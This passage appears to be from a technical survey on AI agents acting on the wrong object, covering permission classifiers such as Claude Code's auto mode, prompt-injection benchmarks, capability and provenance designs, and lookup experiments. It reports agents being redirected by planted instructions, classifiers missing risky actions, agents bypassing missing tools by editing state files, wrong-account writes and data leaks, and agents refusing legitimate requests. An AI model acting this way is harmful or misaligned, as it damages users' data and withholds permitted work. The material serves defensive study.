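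Requests that leave the target open are harder still. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the target's scope, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Its auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked.

Part of the problem was that the classifier never reviewed edits inside the project folder, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. Among the 160 actions it did review, it still missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Auto mode did worst on clean-up tasks, where it missed 92.9% of the bad actions. When the expected command-line tool wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing the files that store a system's state. A check on the tool call therefore protects users only if the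 dangerous calls go through it, and a standard form for actions is meant to remove this weakness.

Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests on purpose, so their figures don't estimate the miss rate in everyday use. But the figures are probably a better guide than the 17% when the instruction is something like "remove the old environment" and several environments exist. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous or Claude lacked context about its environment. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and inputs, but its November documentation still exempts most edits in the working folder.

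The evidence on hijacked agents is more encouraging. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, are more informative. Its Auto-review mode reduced the number of successful attacks from 137 of 720 (19.03%) with full access to 42 (5.83%).

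### What the classifier can't see about job abc123

Anthropic acknowledges that if an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a search or made the number up. The classifier's input may show that the agent queried the cluster, but Anthropic removes the results of tool calls from that input.

Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier mainly to defend against attackers. Tool results include web pages and files that a stranger may have written, so text that misleads the agent could also mislead the classifier. Anthropic also removes the agent's own prose, because a claim such as "this target is definitely agent-owned" might persuade the classifier.

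In Anthropic's tests, the classifier also made better decisions with the shorter record. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made it worse at spotting overreach. With tool calls alone, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the missing results. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's stored credentials to a web address, the classifier can block the action without seeing the file, because the user never asked for it. The argument is weaker when the user did ask for this kind of action. Someone who says "cancel my job" has authorised a cancellation, but the search results might be the only evidence of which job is theirs.

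Later versions of auto mode restore some of the evidence through channels that the agent doesn't control. Before a command that would discard uncommitted changes, Claude Code runs "git status" itself and shows the classifier whether such changes exist. Before code leaves the machine, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Developers can also write a small program that attaches notes for the classifier to a tool's result. But if Claude looks up a repository's visibility with its own command, Claude Code doesn't include the output in its requests to the classifier, according to Anthropic's configuration guide.

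Anthropic added much of this context after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Most of these facts help the classifier judge how much harm a mistake would do. For example, "git status" can show that a reset would destroy an afternoon's work, but not whether the user meant this repository or another one. To judge which object the user meant, auto mode relies largely on whether the user named it. Anthropic's documentation lists several such rules. One blocks deleting a stored resource that Claude didn't create in the session, unless the user named it. Another blocks changes on a shared cluster that reach beyond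 the resource the user named, for example by affecting other people's jobs.

A related rule blocks a forced delete if the target is a shell variable (a placeholder such as "$VAR") and the classifier can't tell what it stands for. The block clears when the user gives the exact path or when Claude reruns the command with the path written out. Writing out the path makes the target visible, but it doesn't prove that the user wanted to delete it.

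Approvals have to be specific too. Telling Claude "you can force-push" doesn't lift a block, while "force-push this branch" does. The agent still has to work out which branch "this branch" refers to, and the approval protects the user only if the command names the branch they had in mind.

Relying on names works well for engineers, who often have the job number or path in front of them, but less well for office work, where people don't refer to a launch plan by its Google Drive ID. For office work, a check on the tool call would need the file's title, owner and last edit, preferably straight from Drive, so that it could flag the deletion of an "old" plan that somebody edited this morning. If the agent clicks by coordinates, trusted software would first have to identify the button or row at that point.

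### Identical calls with different histories

Some errors can't be detected from the tool call, even by a checker that knows everything about the object. *Same Action, Different Justification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this with pairs of cases that end in the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and parameters. In the first case, a verified chain of steps connects the action to a user who requested it. In the second, no verified chain does. A checker separates the pair if it allows the first action and blocks the second.

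A checker that reads only the call receives the same input for both sides of a pair. If it allows that call with probability p, independently each time, it gets both sides right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one in four. If it follows fixed rules, it gives both sides the same verdict, so it never gets both right. Accordingly, the keyword filters in the study scored 0% on all five families of pairs.

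The study also tested a language model that judged the action together with the user's input, which is roughly what auto mode's classifier does. It told cases apart in the two families where the user's request showed the difference, but scored 0% on the other three. Those concerned delegated scope (how much authority was passed along with the task), whether the chain of steps leading to the action could be verified, and ambiguous intent. In a second version of the results, which used three judge models, scores were again near zero on the first two of these and varied by model on ambiguous intent. When the problem was the chain of steps, the judges mostly erred by allowing the action.

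In Claude Code's auto mode, one agent can hand work to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so a target that the first agent guessed would look like the user's own choice. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts, while the user's original request is still available for comparison, and reviews the second agent's work at the end.

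The ICML study proposes a more general remedy, Causal-Chain Authorization. Trusted software records where a request came from, what authority each party passed on and whether the records are complete. The gate checks this history and whether the action matches the stated intent. It separated all five families, with a median delay of 0.1 milliseconds. The perfect score depends on the benchmark's assumption that the recorded history is trustworthy, and many real agents keep no such history.

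Longer chains need more testing. *SudoBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents' permissions, also uses pairs and changes one recorded fact at a time so that a program can set the correct answer. The paper sketches cases in which one colleague forwards another's request and only some of the steps are authenticated, but the released benchmark doesn't include them.

A tool call can also name the wrong object even when the information behind it came by a sound path. *Same Action, Different Justification* notes that an intact path does not guarantee that the content passed along it is correct. If a trusted contact tool returns a genuine record for the wrong Alex, a check on the path alone would let the agent send the email.

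## The case for permissions tied to particular objects

An agent told to delete one launch plan often has permission to delete every file in the user's Google Drive. Checks on the agent's choice or on the finished call are meant to catch a wrong pick. Another approach is to limit which files the agent has permission to delete. If its permission covers only one file, an attempt to delete any other produces an error message. Security engineers had this idea decades before language models, and one of them said an accident with a compiler had convinced him of it.

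### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also set up the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file in a system directory called SYSX. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

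Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to put debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could reject the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. (ScopeGate's lists of approved values need the same kind of upkeep.) Tymshare added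 a way for a program to state whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. That would have protected BILL, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protecting. At one point the rules for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it worked for two parties and couldn't keep their authority separate. It was supposed to write statistics under its own licence and debugging output under the customer's authority, but its requests to the operating system contained only a file name. Tymshare's system used one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to use and another to give it permission. As a result, the compiler used its own licence to write to a file the customer had named, although nobody had approved that combination.

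Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would supply another for the output file. Someone who knew only the name BILL would have no capability to supply. The compiler would also have to specify which capability it was using for each write, or its two sources of authority would mix again.

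Hardy's company built an operating system called KeyKOS on this principle. He had feared that capabilities would fill up the storage, but the resulting systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He was less positive about adding capabilities to a traditional system, because the result sometimes had the drawbacks of both designs. His warning is relevant to agent developers, who mostly have to work with the permissions that existing email, storage and payment services provide.

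### How a file picker grants access

The dialog box for opening a file can work in much the same way. When Yee discussed it in *Aligning Security and Usability* (2004), an ordinary program could already open any of the user's files, so the dialog box only had to give it a file name. Yee proposed starting programs with almost no access and having the dialog box return a handle for the chosen file. The user would click exactly as before, but the click would grant access as well as identify the file.

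Yee calls this "security by designation" and contrasts it with "security by admonition", where software prompts the user to confirm an action. A person who picks a file knows why the program needs it. A warning is usually initiated by the program, often with too little context for the user to decide well, and people who see many warnings learn to dismiss them.

Mac apps that run in a sandbox, which restricts the files they can reach, now get access in this way. According to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, the operating system runs the file panel in a separate process and adds whatever the person selects to the app's sandbox. The developer can limit this access to reading. If the person selects a folder, the app gets access to the items in it and in any nested folders.

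Yee suggested the same treatment for email. Choosing a name from the system's address book would give a program a "mail handle", which would let it write only to that address. An agent told to "email Alex" could open the address book and have the user click on an Alex. If the agent asked "which Alex?" in the chat instead, it might misread the answer or use the wrong address later, whereas a mail handle for one Alex wouldn't let it write to the other.

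However, picking every object by hand would defeat much of the purpose of an agent. Yee accepts that some programs, such as search tools, need access to the whole disk because nobody could designate each file for them. An agent looking for an old launch plan is partly a search tool. A developer can give it broad permission to search and read but require a separate permission for each deletion. The user then has to pick an object only when the agent is about to change something, although in some workplaces even reading the wrong record does harm.

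### When the agent has more access than the user

Companies often give an agent more access than any one of the people who use it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the confused deputy for this setting. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (x, y) ∈ R means x may access y. An agent that accesses a target t for a user is a confused deputy when

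(user, t) ∉ R but (agent, t) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show them everyone's salary. The employee can't open the human resources database, but the agent can, because it also does administrative work there. If the agent answers, it uses its own permission on behalf of someone who lacks it. An agent that acted only with the employee's permissions would get an error.

This condition differs from a wrong-object action because it doesn't depend on which object the user meant. Tymshare's customer named BILL and the compiler wrote to BILL, so the object was the intended one (e = e*), but the customer had no right to it. If a user has two old launch plans in their own Drive, they are allowed to delete either, so the condition is never met, but the agent can still delete the wrong one.

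Agents aren't yet good at noticing on their own when a requester lacks permission. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 100 workplace tasks, each in two versions with the same request. A fact in the company's records made the request permissible in one version and forbidden in the other. In 26 of the tasks, that fact concerned whether the request was about the right record or person. An agent passed a task only if it did the work in the permitted version and caused no harm in either. The best configuration, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the tasks, about the same as Gemini 4 Neon at 59.3%.

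Astra explicitly refused or deferred 31.8% of the legitimate requests. Gemini 4 Neon had the opposite problem. It never took a forbidden action such as a payment or an export, but in 34.3% of the forbidden versions it opened a protected record before finding out whether it was allowed to. An agent that is comparing candidates can easily make this mistake, because the natural way to tell two customers apart is to open both files. Zhao and Lin used earlier models' results to decide which tasks to keep, so the scores probably understate how well agents do on ordinary requests.

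A second experiment suggests that most of the agents' failures came from omitting the check. On 12 new tasks with restricted records, four models had pass rates between 30.6% and 86.1%. When the prompt listed the conditions to confirm, without saying whether they held, all four had pass rates of at least 97%. This is a good argument for attaching the condition to the record, where the storage system would apply it whether or not the agent checked.

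### When a stranger's text supplies the account

A user can have the right to use an object without having chosen it. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that has to order ingredients for dinner. The recipe page contains a line telling the assistant to use a particular payment card, and it does. A permission check finds no problem because the card belongs to the user, and a test of whether the action serves the task finds none because the order is the one the user wanted. Neither check detects that the choice of card came from the recipe page instead of the user.

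Siu and colleagues count this as a violation because the choice of card came from a source without authority, but their combined formula for a secure action would allow it. The formula lets outside text determine an action if the action serves the user's goal. They include this exception so that a cook can follow a recipe's oven temperature, but paying for the ingredients serves the goal too. Outside text should be able to set the oven temperature but not choose the card, so a workable rule has to distinguish the arguments an outsider may supply from those an outsider may not.

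Provenance tracking can enforce such a rule. One of the best-known designs is CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes it as dividing the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan, while a quarantined model handles untrusted material and must produce output in a fixed format. CaMeL also labels every value with its origin and who may access it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. It calls the labels "capabilities", which is confusing because they are records attached to data, while Hardy's capabilities are references that let a program use an object.

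Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the launch plan. His address is in the meeting notes." The privileged model might write this plan:

1. Read the meeting notes.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from them.
3. Fetch the launch plan.
4. Email the launch plan to the address from step 2.

The plan is complete before either model sees the notes. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, the software in designs of this kind puts untrusted tool results into variables, so the planning model can pass the notes along without reading them. Instructions planted in the notes therefore can't add a fifth step that emails the plan to somebody else.

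Anyone who can edit the notes can still change who receives the email in step 4. If one of five colleagues with edit access replaces Bob's address, the agent follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the wrong person. Setting the plan in advance protects the order of the steps but not the values that pass through them, so the labels have to protect those values.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe how such labels can work in FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. One kind of label is the set of people who could have written a value. When software combines two values, the result gets the union of their labels. If A, B and C can edit one document and B, C and D can edit another, any of the four could have influenced a text based on both. The address from the meeting notes would have all five editors in its label. A policy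 that accepts recipients only from the user or the company directory would reject that address, and the agent would have to look Bob up or ask.

The software would reject the address even if nobody had changed it, because the label records only who could have changed a value. A looser policy might accept an address that only Bob can edit, since he knows it best. To apply that rule, the software would first have to know which Bob the user meant.

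In FIDES, a developer can require a message's recipient to be trusted while allowing its text to come from the web. A call fails if any argument breaks its rule. *SPA* (2026), a similar design that also plans first, works the same way.

Labels can also catch some honest mistakes. Costa and colleagues use a second kind of label that lists who may read a value, and the agent can send the value only to those people. Suppose Alex Chen may read the launch plan but Alex Ruiz may not. An agent that picks Ruiz's address by mistake can't send him the document, even though the address came from a trusted contact list. If both may read it, the label doesn't stop the email from going to the wrong Alex, but the email reveals nothing he couldn't have opened himself.

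Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with an attacker's instructions hidden in the emails, files and other data. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack and completed 8% more tasks than a simpler agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1 (both models are now old). The simpler agent completed fewer tasks because, once it reads one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted too. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on the same benchmark, and they attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted inputs as equally risky. They propose a quick confirmation when an agent moves a file within the user's own space, with the strictest checks kept for irreversible or external actions.

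Designers of these systems also build in exceptions, because an agent that could never act on outside information would be of little use. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a plan can explicitly endorse an untrusted value, which then passes the later checks. The two attacks that succeeded in its tests both did so through such endorsements.

FIDES makes a subtler exception when the quarantined model may answer only yes or no. A policy can then accept the answer for important actions, because hostile text can influence only one bit. That is reasonable for many questions, but if there are two old launch plans and the question is whether to delete the first, hostile text can determine the whole choice by influencing that bit.

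### Permissions for a single task

Some newer systems combine provenance with permissions that last only for a particular task or call. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), the agent must request a token for each tool call and state the call's purpose. A policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue the token, and a separate gateway checks it before the call runs.

Their banking policy shows how narrow a token can be. A token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds. The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance, and its stated purpose must be paying a bill or sending a payment. The model could lie about the purpose, so this check mainly stops the agent from taking a token issued for one approved purpose and using it for something else.

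However, the token covers transfers from the bank account in general and doesn't name the payee. AgentCap checks the recipient with a provenance rule. If a recipient appears in untrusted content, such as the text of an incoming transaction, AgentCap accepts it only if it also appears in the user's request or another trusted source.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions.

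| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Some of the remaining attacks only made the agent write something, which a check on tools can't prevent. Others used an argument the policy didn't protect or a field nobody had labelled as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies after reading the benchmark's tools and user tasks, and froze them before the tests. A company whose staff can ask an agent for anything would find it harder to write policies this complete.

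*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that pass work to other agents. Each agent gets a grant that specifies a purpose, the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform and where it may send data. An agent can pass on part of its grant but never more than it has. When the user cancels the task, every grant derived from it stops working.

In one example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent leaves the formatting to a second agent. The contract contains a planted instruction to send its terms to an outside web address. The second agent has permission to send text only to the user, so DelegateGuard blocks the transfer to that address, regardless of how the agent interprets its instructions.

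DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks in a basic test and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that any program that correctly applied their rules would do the same. In a harder test, agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model, could exchange messages and try again after a refusal. Secrets leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 of 45 with DelegateGuard. With DelegateGuard, the agents also completed all 45 runs that contained no attack.

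All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a system of this kind can't prevent such leaks. It checks only the grant, not the content of the message, so it has to treat a comment containing a secret the same as a harmless one.

Narrow permissions can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that may read confidential documents and may email outsiders can leak a document without exceeding either permission. The design in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tracks what an agent has already done and blocks forbidden combinations. Muruaga tested it by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had given in completely. Data theft on AgentDojo fell to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the type of work. Task completion fell by 8.6 or 13.9 points, depending on the settings,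 which was a larger drop than AgentCap's. Muruaga says the design does not aim to check the details of every call or to judge whether a permitted action is the right one.

### Both Alexes are permitted

That second exclusion applies, in some form, to every system in this section. If an agent may act only on the object the user meant, it can't act on a wrong one. If it may also act on another candidate, permissions can't settle the choice, just as ScopeGate's approved lists couldn't. A user who may write to two people called Alex can give an agent a capability for each, but neither capability shows which Alex the user meant by "email Alex". Costa and colleagues likewise note that a model can misread the user even when all its data is trustworthy.

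Setting P = {e*} requires identifying e* before granting access. With a file picker, the user looks at the files and clicks on one. If software turns "delete the old launch plan" into a grant, it has to resolve the mention and can make the same mistakes as the agent. Tran-Truong and colleagues leave identifying the object to a trusted component that sets up the first grant, and state that DelegateGuard neither infers what a user wants nor repairs a grant that is too broad. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends turning a request into a policy that people can review, but lists detecting ambiguity during that step as a research problem.

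Granting access early can even make the choice harder. At the start of a task, the software has little besides the user's sentence. The agent may later open the files, see that one launch plan was replaced in June and work out which plan the user meant by "old". A comparison by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao suggests that deciding too early can block legitimate work. They tested AgentCap against Progent, in which a model writes a policy for the agent. Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model expected from the task, so they blocked legitimate calls that used other values. The two systems stopped about as many attacks, but with GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 68.04% of tasks under Progent and 78.35% under AgentCap.

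A developer can avoid this by granting permission only after the search. The agent would show the user the launch plans it had found, and the user's click on one would authorise the agent to delete only that file. This is in effect a binding check in which the user makes the decision and the storage system enforces it, but it works only if the right file is on the list.

Granting more at once saves users the trouble of picking individual files, but it brings back the original problem. A user who selects the whole "Launch" folder puts all three launch plans within the agent's reach. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a capability for an entire email service still allows far too much. In DelegateGuard's tests, adding a single outside destination "for convenience" let 30 of the 45 attacks through, although the program enforcing the grants hadn't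 changed. But somebody has to keep renewing narrow grants. *AgentBound* (2025), which limits what an agent's tool servers can access, needs the user's consent on every run if the folders change each time.

Permissions can also hide an ambiguity. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a launch plan, meaning the one in a colleague's folder, but the user has permission only to read that file. If the software filters out files the user can't delete before it looks for candidates, a different plan may be the only one left and look like a clear match. The agent then deletes a file the user wanted to keep. The software should identify the object first and then check the permission, so that the user gets a refusal about the right file.

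Even a grant that covers several candidates can limit the damage from a wrong choice. A single-use permission, like AgentCap's token for payments, would let a mistaken agent delete one launch plan but not all three. A grant can also restrict the operation. If an agent can move files to Google Drive's trash but not delete them permanently, the user can recover a wrongly chosen launch plan.

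## The case for fixing the search that supplies the candidates

If a user has two old launch plans and the search tool returns only one, later checks have little evidence that the instruction is ambiguous. The entity-aware gate has a single candidate to score, the finished call looks ordinary, and the user's permissions cover both files. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that making irreversible actions safe has to depend partly on the tools that look up records. They support this with a standard for when an agent may act, a proof about the limits of later checks, and experiments that varied what a search returned.

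### When an agent may act

A user who says "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that one reservation fits the description. Linguists call an assumption like this a presupposition. Listeners normally go along with one unless something contradicts it, and for an agent, a search result that counts two matching reservations is a contradiction. Under the standard, the agent has to deal with every claim behind an action before the user loses the chance to object. It can do so in three ways:

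- The agent has seen that the claim holds, for example because a search that lists every match returned one reservation.
- The agent has asked, and the user has settled the question, for example by naming the flight.
- The agent has told the user about the doubt while there is still time to undo the action.

In symbols, let Π(u) be the claims that the instruction u relies on. Treat each claim φ as the set of situations in which it is true, and let σ be the set of situations that fit everything the agent has observed. The agent may act if every φ in Π(u) meets at least one of these conditions:

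σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D.

Q contains the claims the agent asked the user about as open questions, V contains the claims the user then settled in favour of the action or explicitly let pass, and D contains the claims the agent disclosed in time.

Suppose two reservations match, FR-5113 and FR-5832. If the search lists both, the claim that only one fits is false, and the agent has to ask which one the user means. The agent also has to ask if the search returns only FR-5113 but reports two matches. If the search returns FR-5113 without a count, the agent can't tell whether the claim is true. An agent that uses a first-match lookup, which returns one record however many match, would therefore have to ask every time, even when only one reservation matches.

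That rule is strict because it applies no matter how rare duplicates are. A company whose customers almost never share a name might reasonably refuse to question all of them. But it could avoid most of the questions by having the search report how many records matched.

### What no later check can do

Adding a more careful prompt, a gate or a second model cannot always replace fixing the search. Zhao and colleagues prove that none of these can make an agent more careful specifically when a second record exists, if everything the agent may look up is the same whether or not that record exists.

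Let α₁ be the probability that the agent acts before asking its first question when one record matches, and α₂ the same probability when two match. If every permitted lookup returns its results with the same probabilities in both cases, then α₁ = α₂. This is because the agent starts with the same instruction in both cases, so it chooses its first lookup in the same way. The results of that lookup have the same distribution, so the agent's next move does too, and so on until it asks or acts.

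The same reasoning applies to an added check. If the check lowers α₁ by r₁ and α₂ by r₂, then r₁ = r₂. For example, suppose an agent uses a lookup that returns only the first match, and it goes ahead with a cancellation in 90% of runs, whether one record matches or two. A developer adds a warning to the prompt, and the agent now cancels in 40% of the two-record runs. It must also cancel in 40% of the one-record runs, so the warning lowers the rate of correct cancellations in those runs by 50 percentage points.

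In practice, lookups may give a faint hint of a second record. The total-variation distance, TV, measures how strong the hint can be. It is the largest difference in probability that the two cases give to any set of transcripts, where a transcript is the sequence of lookups and results before the agent asks or acts. The general bound is

|α₁ − α₂| ≤ TV.

Suppose the lookup adds a "possible duplicate" flag to 10% of results when two records match and never when only one does, and the two cases are otherwise alike. The TV distance between them is then 0.10, so an agent that acts in 90% of one-record runs must act in at least 80% of two-record runs. For an added check, r₁ and r₂ can differ by at most the sum of the TV distances without and with the check, which is 0.20 here. If a check lowers the action rate by 50 percentage points when two records match, it must therefore lower it by at least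 30 points when only one does.

The proof covers any check that reads the transcript, including one that requests more of the lookups already permitted. It doesn't cover a check with a new source of information, such as a gate that runs its own complete search of the reservations. That gate could tell the two cases apart, but to build it, the developer would have to fix the search.

### A second record hidden, counted or listed

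To test how search results affect agents' behavior, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests, such as the one about Sophia Silva, and kept each request fixed while they changed the results. When two records matched, they fitted the description equally well, so only the user could have chosen between them. The system prompt stated only the agent's role. Each agent had 80 runs in each condition, and the table shows how often it carried out the irreversible action. The 36 earlier agents came from many developers, and the other three were the newest Claude and GPT models available in October 2026.

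| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One match, the only one | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| First of two matches, no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| First of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| First of two, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
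| First of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the search hid the second record, agents of both generations behaved much as if there were only one, as the bound predicts. This row tests the search tool more than the agents. The tool had the same description as the one that returned every match, so an agent that trusted the description had no reason to suspect a second record.

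The note appeared whether or not a second record existed, so the newest models were just as cautious when there was none, acting in only 4%, 13% and 6% of those runs. A count is more useful because it changes with the number of matches. The newest models opened the second record in every run with a count and never acted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Zhao and colleagues tested separately, also opened it every time and acted in at most 4% of runs.

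Most earlier agents could read the count but did not use it. When asked how many records matched, Qwen3 Coder Next correctly reported two in 99% of runs, yet when the task was to act, it acted in 95% of runs. Across the earlier agents, 8.4% of runs in which the agent opened the second record ended in an action, compared with 73.9% of runs in which it did not. Agents that open the second record may be more careful in general, so these figures don't prove that opening it prevented the errors. Within a single model, gpt-oss-120b, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs that opened the second record from 8% to 95%. Its acting rate with two records fell from 95% to 3%, while it continued to act in nearly all runs with one.

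Listing both records stopped most agents, but it worked less well when the request began with an item that had only one match. In one variation, the user first asked the agent to cancel the reservation for Daniel Okafor, who had only one, and then the reservation for Sophia Silva, who had two. Of the 36 earlier agents, 29 went ahead with the second request in at least a third of runs, even though the list showed both of her reservations. In 87% of the runs where agents went ahead, they cancelled (or deleted, or closed) both matches.

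Zhao and colleagues also tested a firm instruction to ask the user, rather than choose for them, when a description fits more than one record. The tests of the entity-aware gate had no such instruction. When the lookup reported a count of two, the instruction reduced how often the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. Seven agents followed it selectively and still acted on clear requests, but sixteen became so hesitant that they carried out at most a quarter of clear requests. When the lookup returned only the first match, with no note, no agent's rate of acting differed by more than 9 percentage points between one matching record and two, even with the instruction.

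Reassurance from the user can make agents more likely to act when they shouldn't. When the request ended with "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" and the search counted two, the 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on clear requests went ahead in 78% of runs, up from 65% without the sentence. GLM-4.7 changed most. It opened the second record in 5% of runs, down from 79%, and acted in 95%, up from 9%. The newest models still read both records and never acted.

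Agents were better at checking a statement about the record they were about to change. In one task, the user said that a folder was empty, but its record showed one item. Agents that normally acted when such a statement was true deleted the folder, or did the equivalent in other tasks, in 28% of runs, compared with 67% without the statement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check claims about the record they are about to change but trust claims about other records. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two kinds of task differ in several other ways.

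Acting first and disclosing the doubt afterwards had little success. When 13 earlier agents had a tool to restore what they had cancelled, some acted more often. Of the 12 that acted on a counted second record, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs.

### Two customers with the same name

Those requests were short and artificial, so Zhao and colleagues also modified a standard benchmark in which agents serve an online shop's customers, who are played by another language model. The shop's lookup takes a name and zip code and returns the first customer who matches. No two of the benchmark's 500 customers share both details, so the original tasks don't test what happens when two do.

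In each of 87 tasks, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the first but a different street and different orders. Thirteen earlier agents did each task once per condition, for 1,131 conversations in each condition. The table covers runs in which the simulated customer knew their own street address. A wrong-account write is a change to the other customer's records or a use of their payment method. A leak is a message that repeats a detail found only in the other customer's records, such as an email address or order number. The table separately counts messages that mention only the other customer's street.

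| Lookup | Wrong-account writes | Leaks | Other street named | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no second customer | – | – | – | 66.0% |
| Original, other customer stored first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| Original, other customer stored second | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 65.0% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with streets partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
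| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With the original lookup, the order of the records in the database determined whether the other customer's account was at risk. When that customer came first, agents usually read the profile, took it for the requester's and carried on. The newest models also made this mistake. In 40 conversations each, with a customer who hadn't been given a street address to offer, Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 wrong-account writes and GPT-6.1 Sol made 7. In the earlier experiment, both models were given a count of the records and opened every one, but this lookup didn't provide a count.

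A lookup that returned every match prevented most of the wrong writes but caused a privacy problem. Agents opened both matching accounts to work out which one belonged to the requester, and in almost a third of conversations they then revealed something from the wrong one.

The benefit of returning the full list also depended on the customer having a useful answer. In a second set of runs, the simulated customer knew only what the original task supplied, which in 59 of the 87 tasks was a name and a zip code. In these runs, returning every match made no clear difference to the share of conversations that finished the task without a wrong write or a leak (33.9%, compared with 34.9% under the original lookup). When the other customer came first, agents with the full list made 86 wrong-account writes, and before 67 of them the agent had asked which account was right. The simulated customers usually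 answered, but they didn't know their own email addresses and often picked one that the agent had read out. Real customers would usually do better, though they too might say yes to an account number they don't recognise.

Masking the house numbers let agents ask the customer to choose without opening both profiles. Wrong writes almost disappeared, but the agents asked by reading out the options, such as "7** Park Avenue" and "2** Elm Street". They told the customer the name of a stranger's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this was possible.

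The street check avoids this by comparing streets on the shop's server. If two customers match, the lookup returns an error that gives the number of matches and requires a street address. The agent asks the customer for the street, passes on the answer and receives an account only if exactly one stored street matches. Otherwise it receives another error, which contains no names, account numbers or streets. If the customer knows the street and answers truthfully, this design rules out wrong-account writes and leaks, so the zeros in the table are expected. The more informative result is that completion stayed level with the one-customer runs. The difference was 0.4 points (95% interval −4.2 to 5.1), and no agent fell more than 6 points below its own one-customer score.

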